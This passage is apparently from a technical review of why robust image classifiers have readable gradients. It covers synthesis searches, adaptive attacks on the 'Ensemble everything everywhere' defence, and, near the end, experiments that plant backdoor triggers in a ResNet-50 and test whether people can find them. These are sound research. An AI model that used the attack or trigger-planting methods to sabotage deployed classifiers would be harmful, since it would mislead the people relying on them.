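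They tested this by improving or worsening the match during training. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training plus score matching, which fits a density using only its gradients. A second network was trained to move one term of the score-matching objective in the opposite direction, and a third had only a penalty on gradient size. They then followed each network's logit gradients from random starting images and had an independent classifier label the results.

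| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Synthesized images the other classifier labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Match made worse | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

None of the images were realistic, but those from the last two networks were smoother and less noisy, and these networks also had the most readable gradients. This result supports the account. Surprisingly, the penalty on gradient size, which was not designed to model images, did better than score matching.

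The off-manifold and energy-based accounts overlap because the score-matching objective contains the squared size of the gradient, plus a term for the curvature of the log-density. The off-manifold account explains why shrinking the gradient should make it more readable, and the energy-based account explains why following such a gradient produces an image of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score matching and adversarial training have similar effects, but did not test the conjecture.

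If the energy-based account is right, a synthesized image of a dog shows a typical dog under the network's implicit model. The image can include features that dogs share with every other class and that play no part in the decision.

### When the data are too sparse for a manifold

The manifold accounts assume that training images are dense enough to trace out a surface. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study the case where they aren't. A ReLU network is exactly linear near a training image x, so its outputs are f(x) = Jx + b, where each row of J is the gradient of one logit. Walker and colleagues call a network normal-aligned if every row of J is a multiple of x. They prove that for sparse data, such a network achieves the lowest training loss under a limit on the size of J and b. They also prove that it has the greatest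 local robustness among linear approximations that classify x correctly and have a bounded b.

They use the same linear example to explain why ordinary training falls short. Any part of a gradient at right angles to x has no effect on Jx, so removing it would not lower the loss at x. Adding a little noise to x makes that part affect the output, and penalizing the resulting changes removes it. For very small noise, this penalty equals the squared size of J.

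Normal alignment, however, predicts a different gradient. On a manifold, the gradient at a photograph of a cat could point toward rounder ears or a longer muzzle. In a normal-aligned network, it could only be a stronger or fainter copy of the photograph, including the background, and would be the same for every class apart from its sign and strength. Such a gradient would be easy to recognize but reveal almost nothing about the decision. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) also measures readability as the alignment between the gradient and the image, and finds that this alignment is more strongly linked to robustness in more linear networks.

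Walker and colleagues did not test readability, and they applied their work to small tasks and tabular data. In their experiments, normal alignment fell as they added more altered copies of the training images. Large photographic datasets with heavy augmentation are therefore probably closer to the manifold case. Normal alignment also can't explain how robust networks turn noise into a picture of a chosen class.

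### Training for readable gradients

All of these accounts explain how robustness leads to readable gradients. To test whether readable gradients also lead to robustness, Ganz and colleagues had to produce them without robust training. They trained networks only on unperturbed images and added a term to the ordinary loss that encourages the gradient for each class t to point in the same direction as a target g(x, t).

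Some of the targets were very simple. One was the difference between the current image and a single training image of class t, the same one throughout training. The most elaborate came from diffusion models, as the difference between the score with the class label and the score without it. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

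| Training | No attack | L2 attack, 0.5 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients toward one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from diffusion models | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| L2 adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Under the L2 attack, the network with diffusion targets came close to the adversarially trained ones. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it scored 66.0%, against 46.3% for the best adversarially trained network. The choice of target appears to matter more for a vision transformer than for ResNet-18, where the simple targets did surprisingly well. On the transformer, the single-image target gave only 15.5% under the L2 attack, compared with 61.0% for the diffusion target.

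Training a gradient to point in a given direction may also change its length, and shorter gradients by themselves make a network harder to attack. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, had separated the two. They trained networks to match gradient pictures taken from a robust model, with an added penalty on gradient size. As a control, they scrambled the pixels of each target, which kept its values but destroyed the picture. Their results on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks were:

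| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Size penalty and scrambled targets | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Size penalty and readable targets | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| L2 adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Scrambled targets produced well over half of the improvement at 4/255 but almost none at 8/255. Most of the improvement at 4/255 therefore didn't depend on what the gradient depicted. In a similar test on handwritten digits, robustness fell steadily as the experimenters scrambled a larger share of the pixels.

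The readable targets came from a robust model, so they may have passed on that model's choice of pixels, with readability as a side effect. Targets prepared in the same way from a standard model did no better than scrambled ones. Noack and colleagues argue that this is not simple copying, because smoothing the robust model's gradients made them better targets in most tests. The objection does not apply to the networks of Ganz and colleagues, whose targets did not come from a robust classifier. Together, the two studies give fair evidence that training for class-like gradients adds some robustness beyond the effect of gradient size.

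### A readable classifier that was much less robust than it seemed

It doesn't follow that a classifier with readable gradients must be robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made this stronger claim as their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis": if attacks on a model typically look interpretable to people, the model will also be robust. They built a classifier to support it. The classifier receives each 32-by-32 image as a stack of copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all enlarged to full size, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It makes a separate prediction from each of several layers and combines them by a rule called CrossMax:

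1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate by being very confident.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it, so that no class can dominate through a single layer.
3. For each class, take a middling or high-ranked score across the layers (the third highest in the released code), not the average.

Attacks on this classifier produced recognizable images of the target class. Without adversarial training, it was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was about five percentage points above the best specialized method at the time.

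The design could also explain the readable gradients, even if the classifier doesn't rely on robust features. If each pixel of the 4-by-4 copy is the average of an 8-by-8 block, the gradient that passes back through that copy is the same across the whole block. The input therefore biases the classifier toward coarse patterns, much as *Direct Ascent Synthesis* later biased its search.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack had failed mainly because the gradients were misleading. The random changes to the input made the loss so jagged that small steps got stuck, and CrossMax hid the direction of nearby errors. They trained their own copies with the released code and strengthened the attack in stages, testing each on 100 images:

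| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy with averaging in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using the better of two attacks on each image lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. Some of the successful perturbations were clearly interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not. Zhang and colleagues note that ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients and only modest robustness.

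The first version of their report put the robustness near zero because of a bug in the attack. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that perturbations could therefore reach 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. With the budget enforced, Fort got a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger model that combines predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. The two sides tested different models, so 13.6% and 20% don't contradict each other. Both results show some robustness, but Fort's reply doesn't restore the original 48%.

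Fort also questions whether the model is always wrong when an attack succeeds. In a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong class as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer may be reasonable. The studies of Elsayed and Gaziv make this plausible in principle, but two selected images aren't enough to tell how often it happens, and the audience didn't have the original images for comparison.

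The theorem of Srinivas and colleagues allows a classifier to have readable gradients without being robust. It concerns the gradient at one image and vanishingly small noise, whereas an attack at 8/255 takes hundreds of steps and can reach images where the gradient is different. The networks of Ganz and colleagues have neither random inputs nor CrossMax, so AutoAttack is a more reliable test of their robustness, though an attack designed for them would be better evidence.

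### Gradients that can change without changing any answer

Srinivas and Fleuret raised a more basic objection to reading gradients, which applies to robust and standard models alike. Take any function g(x) and add it to every logit. The probability of class i becomes

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

because the factor exp(g) appears in every term and cancels. The classifier gives the same probabilities for every possible image, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. One could choose g so that every logit gradient contained the outline of a teapot, even in a classifier that had never learned about teapots. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19. Altering the network in this way strongly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits and left those computed after the softmax unchanged.

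The objection doesn't apply to gradients in which g cancels. The gradient of the usual loss for class i is −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ. Adding g to every logit contributes −∇g to the first term and +∇g to the second, since the probabilities sum to one. g cancels in the gradient of a probability or a log-probability for the same reason, and it cancels directly in the difference between two logits. Ordinary PGD attacks follow the loss gradient, so their perturbations don't depend on g. Feature visualization of a class usually follows the gradient of a single logit, so the images it produces can depend on g.

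The objection also affects the readability experiments of Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju. It doesn't apply to their theorem about the optimal classifier, which uses log-probabilities, but their experiments used gradients of the logits, taken before the softmax. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, they summed the logit gradients of all ten classes, which gives ten times the gradient of the average logit. Subtracting the average logit from every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparison measured only the part of the gradient that doesn't affect them. Using the logit of one class gave the same overall result, but that gradient still includes the gradient of the average logit.

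Nobody has shown that ordinary or robust training hides unrelated images in the logits, and the energy-based account suggests why the shared part would resemble real images. But a logit gradient can accurately depict typical images and still misrepresent the decision. Small ripples can distort loss gradients, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that these gradients also shrink almost to nothing when the classifier is very confident, which lets noise dominate. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids both this shrinkage and the arbitrary shift, so it better shows why a classifier prefers one class to another, though ripples can still distort it.

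## Separating the classifier's contribution from the search's

The shapes in a recognizable perturbation can come from the classifier's gradient or from the search that turns the gradient into an image. Robust training changes the gradient g itself, while a constrained search changes how g is used without changing the classifier. With a multi-resolution stack or a generator, each small step moves the image along Mg instead of g, where M is an operation that strengthens some patterns and weakens or deletes others. Averaging over shifts and noise also filters the gradient, while a smoothness penalty adds a term that doesn't depend on the classifier.

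The finished image reflects only the filtered gradient. Two classifiers will produce the same step if their gradients differ only in what M deletes, as in the two-pixel example. To find out what the classifier and the search each contribute, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed.

### Four combinations of classifier and search

| | Unconstrained search | Constrained search |
|---|---|---|
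| Standard model | Almost always noise | Often recognizable, but sometimes a photograph that looks unchanged |
| Robust model | Often parts of objects or whole ones, though not for every class or starting image | The clearest pictures |

The experiments behind these four cells differ in more than the classifier and the search. Santurkar and colleagues started their robust model's search from blurred blends of target photographs, while other experimenters started from noise. In some experiments, people judged the pictures by choosing from a short list of names. In others, the judges were other networks or the experimenters. Many of the best pictures from constrained searches on standard models came from CLIP, which was trained on far more images than the robust ResNets were.

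In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) covered three of the cells with one procedure and human judges. They started from white noise and changed it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph, much as Engstrom and colleagues had done. People then sorted the results into 16 categories. For ten standard models, recognition fell to near chance for images matched at the last layers, even though the networks gave those images the same labels as the photographs. Images from all five adversarially trained models were more recognizable, though still less so than photographs.

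For a standard AlexNet, adding a smoothness penalty to the search also helped, but less than adversarial training did, so a lack of smoothness can't fully explain why standard models produce noise. The test was also generous, because the activations of a particular photograph carry much more information than a single class score.

Feather and colleagues found that among 25 adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognizable images (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). They also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. One filters out high frequencies before it downsamples its activations, and the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. The first produced much more recognizable images, so architecture affects recognizability separately from robustness.

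Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not help. Kaur and colleagues did get readable gradients from a network trained on noisy photographs, but their search also averaged over noise, and their training noise was much stronger. It had a standard deviation of 0.5, which over 150,528 values gives a typical L2 size of about 194, whereas adversarial training on such images commonly uses a budget of about 3.

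*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) compared a standard and a robust CLIP encoder under the same searches. The robust encoder was made with a small L2 budget of 1.5, or about one brightness level per value. Ganz and Elad used each encoder in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves until the drawing matches a text. They ran each encoder with and without random views, which are altered copies of the drawing that the search averages over. They then used two separate CLIP models to match each drawing to one of 100 texts, so guessing would be right 1% of the time.

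| Search | Judge | Standard CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves only | ViT-H/14 | 1% | 32% |
| Curves and random views | ViT-H/14 | 70% | 72% |
| Curves only | ConvNeXt | 2% | 19% |
| Curves and random views | ConvNeXt | 31% | 52% |

Robust training adds almost nothing once the search uses random views when ViT-H/14 is the judge, but with ConvNeXt as the judge it adds about as much with random views (21 points) as without them (17 points). The size of the classifier's contribution therefore depends on the judge, and neither judge was a person. The "curves only" rows are also partly constrained, since a set of curves can't draw pixel noise.

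Ganz and Elad also generated pictures by searching over pixels with the robust encoder. They still used random crops and other alterations, and they took the starting image from a model fitted to low-resolution pictures. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) argues that the need for such alterations suggests the gradients alone are not informative enough to produce realistic images.

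For the constrained column, the survey by Kawar and colleagues comes closest to a like-for-like test with people, because the two images in each pair shared a class label and a random seed. But it measured which image people preferred, not where the class content came from.

### One search on many classifiers

Salvatore and colleagues ran the same unconstrained search on many classifiers to find out what kinds of image each network accepts. For each class, they defined the network's perceptual manifold as all the images it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To draw a sample, they started from random pixel values between 0 and 1, followed the gradient of the class's log-probability, clipped the values to the valid range, and stopped once the confidence passed 90%.

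They summarized the samples with the participation ratio. If pⱼ is the share of the samples' total variance that lies along direction j, the ratio is

d = 1 / Σⱼ pⱼ²

The ratio is 3 when samples vary equally along three directions and no others, and 1 when they vary along only one.

| Network | Values per image | Ratio for accepted images | Ratio for photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
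| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the Wide ResNet and at least 3,450 for full-size CLIP. For photographs it gave about 20 and 45.

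For CLIP, the experimenters accepted an image when its similarity to the text prompt reached 0.6. As a control, they used a prompt of random letters. The set of images accepted for this prompt had the same dimension as the sets for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the images in all of these sets looked like noise. The dimension of CLIP's accepted set therefore doesn't depend on whether the prompt means anything.

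Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. Recognizable samples were rare. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, recognizable samples appeared for horses, dogs and deer, whose ratios were 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced none, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. On ImageNet, samples from the most robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

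Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" fill nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D = 3,072, this distance is about 500 for a thin ellipsoid and about 50 for one that extends in every direction. In the trained networks, the search also moved farther from its starting noise when the ratio was low.

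### How the starting noise affects the result

If a network's confidence changes smoothly with the pixels, any image it accepts with more than 90% confidence can change slightly in every direction and still be accepted. Strictly speaking, the set of accepted images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the collected samples spread, which depends on where the search began.

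Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, but sampling error lowers the measured ratio for N samples of D values each to about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for 3,072 values, almost exactly the result for the standard Wide ResNet, and about 130,800 for 150,528 values, close to the results for ResNet-50 and full-size CLIP. The search barely moved the images before the standard networks accepted them, so the samples kept the spread of the starting noise.

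The finding still matters because it means that almost any noise image has a close neighbour that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. But the measured ratio describes accepted images near noise, and accepted images near photographs could vary differently. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs for one class, trucks. The distances correlated strongly with those from noise and were slightly shorter. This supports their account of why attacks succeed, but they did not measure the dimension of the samples that started from photographs or judge how readable those samples were.

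Samples with a low ratio can also still be mostly noise. Suppose all the samples are uniform noise plus varying amounts of one shared pattern, and the pattern accounts for 20% of the total variance. The ratio falls from 3,072 to about 25, because the shared pattern alone contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum. The fall in the ratio across the 18 networks could therefore come partly from longer searches adding a few strong shared patterns without removing the noise. Another of their results supports this possibility. Even in robust networks, the directions in which the samples varied most overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than chance would predict.

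The 90% threshold is also stricter for some networks than for others. Standard networks often give 95% or more to photographs they classify correctly, while robust ones give 60% to 70%. The search therefore had to make robust networks more confident than a photograph usually does, which may have exaggerated the features in the few recognizable samples. The mismatch is larger for CLIP, which typically scores photographs that fit a short prompt at about 0.3 and white noise at about 0.25. The threshold of 0.6 therefore excludes ordinary photographs of what the prompt describes.

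### One classifier under two searches

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* used the same CLIP architecture, ViT-B/32, and got volcanoes and city skylines where the unconstrained search got noise. In the paper's ablation, a direct search over pixels gave noise. Adding random shifts, pixel noise and two more CLIP models gave some structure, and then adding the multi-resolution stack gave a coherent picture. According to the paper, one model is enough and the other two help only marginally. Neither the stack nor the combination of shifts and pixel noise is sufficient alone.

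CLIP's gradient yields a readable picture only under a constraint. But the same constraint produced both the volcano and the skylines, so the difference between them must come from CLIP and the text.

For many of the published pictures, the experimenters added helper prompts to the text naming the subject. These pushed the image away from lettering and multiple exposures and towards the look of computer-rendered scenes. Helper prompts act through CLIP's gradient, but the experimenters chose them to get better pictures, so they belong to the prior. Pictures made with them are poor evidence of what CLIP associates with the word "volcano" alone.

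The random-letter prompt would also be a useful control here, but the paper does not report such a test. If the stack turned random letters into blotches, the objects in the other pictures would depend on a meaningful text. A recognizable animal would instead mean that the method sometimes produces objects no one asked for.

### When the prior decides

Many constrained searches can be described as looking for the image x that maximizes a product:

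p(y | x) · p(x)

The first factor is the classifier's probability for the target class y, and the second is the weight the prior gives the image. An unconstrained search gives every valid image the same weight. A loose prior penalizes only obvious noise, while a strict one also penalizes faint unnatural patterns. The following invented numbers show how the two factors interact when the target is "dog".

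| Candidate image | Standard model's p(dog) | Robust model's p(dog) | Weight, loose prior | Weight, strict prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph of a car with a faint pattern added | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Noise | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0 |

With no prior, the standard model's best image is the noise. With the loose prior, it is the car with the faint pattern, since 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 beats 0.90. This resembles the nearly invisible edits that Augustin and colleagues got from a standard model and a diffusion model. With the strict prior, the best image is the photograph of the dog. The robust model's best image is the dog with either prior or none.

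The prior easily outweighs the classifier among images that the classifier already accepts, because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising the classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by only 1.1, so the search will prefer the less confident image if the prior favours that image by a larger factor. Raw class scores have no such upper limit, so when a search raises those instead, the balance depends on how heavily the experimenter weights the prior.

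The prior also determines the result whenever the classifier scores images equally. Suppose a classifier responds only to fur and gives both a bare patch of fur and a whole dog a score of 0.9. If the prior gives the whole dog a hundred times the weight of the patch, the search returns a dog with a face that comes entirely from the prior.

A perfect prior would make this problem worse. If p(x) were the true distribution of photographs and the classifier were accurate on them, the product would be proportional to p(x | y), the distribution of photographs of the class. If one classifier recognized dogs by their ears and another by their fur, but both gave the same accurate probabilities for every photograph, the search would return the same dog for both. The classifiers would differ only on images the prior excludes, such as a dog's ears on a furless body.

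### Two arguments about readable content

The case for taking readable content as evidence about the classifier rests on three premises:

1. The search keeps a change only if it raises the class score.
2. The constraint is the same for every class, so it can't be the source of what distinguishes one class from another.
3. Whatever raises the score in a synthesized image also raises it in photographs.

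Searches over pixels nearly satisfy the premise about the class score, except that the constraint adds some smoothing. Searches through a generator do not, because the generator produces features together.

Smoothness penalties, random shifts and the multi-resolution stack constrain the search in the same way for every class. The constraint differs between classes when the search starts from an average of the target class, when the generator receives the class label, or when the search copies statistics from photographs of the class, as VITAL does. Even when the constraint is the same, we can conclude only that the classifier selected the dog, not which part of the dog it needed for that selection.

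The evidence for the premise about photographs is mixed. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow try to make it hold with a method called Prototype Generation. They search over pixels with only random transformations and light penalties on fine detail. They explain in Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, that stronger priors could make features easier to recognize but could also produce sensible-looking artifacts that the model never learned.

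The opposing argument is that the prior would draw something readable whatever the classifier had learned:

1. A strong prior allows only readable images.
2. A classifier needs only one cue to pick out images of the right class.
3. The prior supplies everything else in the picture.

In practice, a strong prior can still allow unreadable results. The stack can represent any image, and even a diffusion model guided by a standard classifier left a photograph looking unchanged. Unconstrained searches on robust models produce readable results that can't come from a prior in the search, although robust training itself introduces human preferences.

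The claim about a single cue is harder to dismiss, because a classifier that responds only to fur does select dogs, and the finished picture doesn't show that it ignored the face. But the claim still implies that the classifier had learned something about dogs. If it had learned nothing, a prior with no information about the target could still produce a readable picture, but the picture would match the target only by chance.

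When the prior is strong, a picture's readability is therefore weak evidence about the classifier. Whether the picture shows the target class is better evidence, provided that no other part of the search was given that class. Finding out which visible features affect the classifier's output requires testing them on images that the search did not produce.

### What synthesized images can predict

Geirhos and colleagues showed how far a synthesized picture can depart from a network's behaviour on photographs. Besides building a circuit that detects synthesized images, they found a way to manipulate the pictures without a detector. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they added a second filter to each unit, with a threshold so high that no training photograph made the filter respond. A synthesis search pushes activations far beyond what photographs produce, so it crosses the threshold, and the added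 filter then shapes the picture instead of the original filter. All 512 units in the layer gave nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

They also proved a limit that needs no tampering. Suppose a visualization shows the images at which a unit's activation is highest and lowest. Consider two units that receive images of two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1:

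f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

h(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and h both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so a perfect visualization is the same for both. For the image (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and h gives 0.1. Someone who had seen only the visualizations couldn't tell whether a unit's response to this image would be nearer its maximum or its minimum.

The general theorem applies to neural networks, and even to functions known to be monotonic or convex. If we know only the extreme images and their activations, the best guaranteed prediction for a new image is the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation. The guarantee improves only under very restrictive assumptions, such as that the function changes very slowly or is a linear function of a single number.

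This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but a picture can still help with the networks and photographs people study. MACO images, for instance, helped people predict a classifier's preferences. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, which fits both their theorem and that experiment.

### Can people find planted triggers?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested diagnosis directly by planting faults whose causes they knew. They trained a ResNet-50 for two more epochs on ImageNet after altering or relabelling a small share of the photographs. The network learned 12 triggers of three kinds:

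- Four small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made it answer "bullfrog". They worked on 92% to 98% of test images.
- Four styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin for "ice cream". They worked on 82% to 100%.
- Four everyday objects, such as a fork for "cicada". They worked on 31% to 43%.

The experimenters then applied nine synthesis methods to the network. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

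| Average success | Method | What constrains the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group | Patches made by changing a generator's activations | Generator and random transformations |
| Highest group | Patches from a generator retrained for the attack | Generator and random transformations |
| Highest group | Natural images that activate the network like the generated patches | A fixed collection of photographs |
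| Highest group | Target class drawn by a CPPN, a small network that produces patterns | The CPPN |
| Middle | Adversarial patches; inner neurons drawn by a CPPN | Smoothness and transformations; the CPPN |
| Lowest group | Fourier images of the target class and of inner neurons | Fourier parameterization |
| Lowest group | TABOR, a method for recovering small triggers | Penalties on the recovered pattern |

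With the best method, people identified the right trigger 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognize the trigger guessed at random, people recognized it in about 42% of cases. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together worked slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. No method revealed the style triggers, although these were among the most reliable at fooling the network.

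Since the network and its triggers stayed the same, the differences between methods come from the searches. For the target class, replacing the Fourier parameterization with a CPPN moved feature visualization from the lowest group to the highest. The CPPN isn't trained on photographs, so a search can be diagnostic without a prior learned from them.

The generator's success is also hard to attribute to its prior alone. It had learned the ImageNet classes, but the experimenters chose trigger objects outside those classes. It therefore had no fork class, although forks appear in some photographs of food.

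The percentages should be read with caution because people had to choose an answer even when the pictures were useless. Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones. Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted triggers, which tend to create unusually strong associations.

Naming the right trigger still doesn't show that the generated patch worked through its visible content. The natural-image method comes closer to testing this because it searches for ordinary pictures that affect the network in the same way. With the four true patch triggers among its candidates, the method ranked the correct one in its top ten in only two of the four cases.

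In a larger test on a ResNet-18, they pasted pieces of natural images into photographs of one class to make the network classify them as a similar class. Of 50,000 pieces selected for their resemblance to generated patches, 6.9% succeeded on at least half of the photographs. Among pieces cut from photographs of the target class, 10.4% did. When the source was an item of clothing and the target was a traffic object, only one piece in 1,000 succeeded that often.

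### Controls that change only the classifier

The simplest control replaces the trained classifier with one that has random weights, as Väth and colleagues did. Any class content that still appears comes from elsewhere in the search, and in their case it came mostly from the robust helper. This control can't show whether a trained classifier relies on the face or the fur, because an untrained one relies on neither.

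Comparing the classifier with a copy that lacks the feature in question is more precise. The search, the target and nearly everything the network has learned stay the same, so anything that appears for only one copy must come from the difference between them. Planted triggers make this comparison possible because the experimenter can keep the network from before the trigger was planted.

The competition that followed the benchmark provides some evidence that this comparison helps. It asked entrants to identify four secret objects that the network had learned to associate with a wrong class, by any means they liked:

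| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained generator (RFLA-Gen2) | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Ranked list of words (TextCAVs) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Diffusion model refining a patch (FEUD) | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Pixel search with weak priors (Prototype Generation) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
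| Natural images resembling generated patches | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Two entries found all four objects, and both used a clean network for comparison. TextCAVs, which produces no pictures, measures how sensitive the network's class score is to a concept named in words, then ranks the concepts by how much this sensitivity exceeds that of an ordinary ImageNet network. The generator entry looked for differences between the altered and clean networks' predictions when choosing which patches to trust. It also set a new record in the test with crowdworkers.

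Casper and colleagues did not test the entries with and without the clean network, so the clean network's contribution is uncertain. The entrants were also researchers who could use their own judgement. Prototype Generation found three of the four objects using much weaker priors than the generator's. But it also reports that maximizing the class score tended to bring out the class's strong natural features and hide the planted one. A picture can therefore be faithful to the classifier and still omit a faulty cue, because other features support the same class more strongly.
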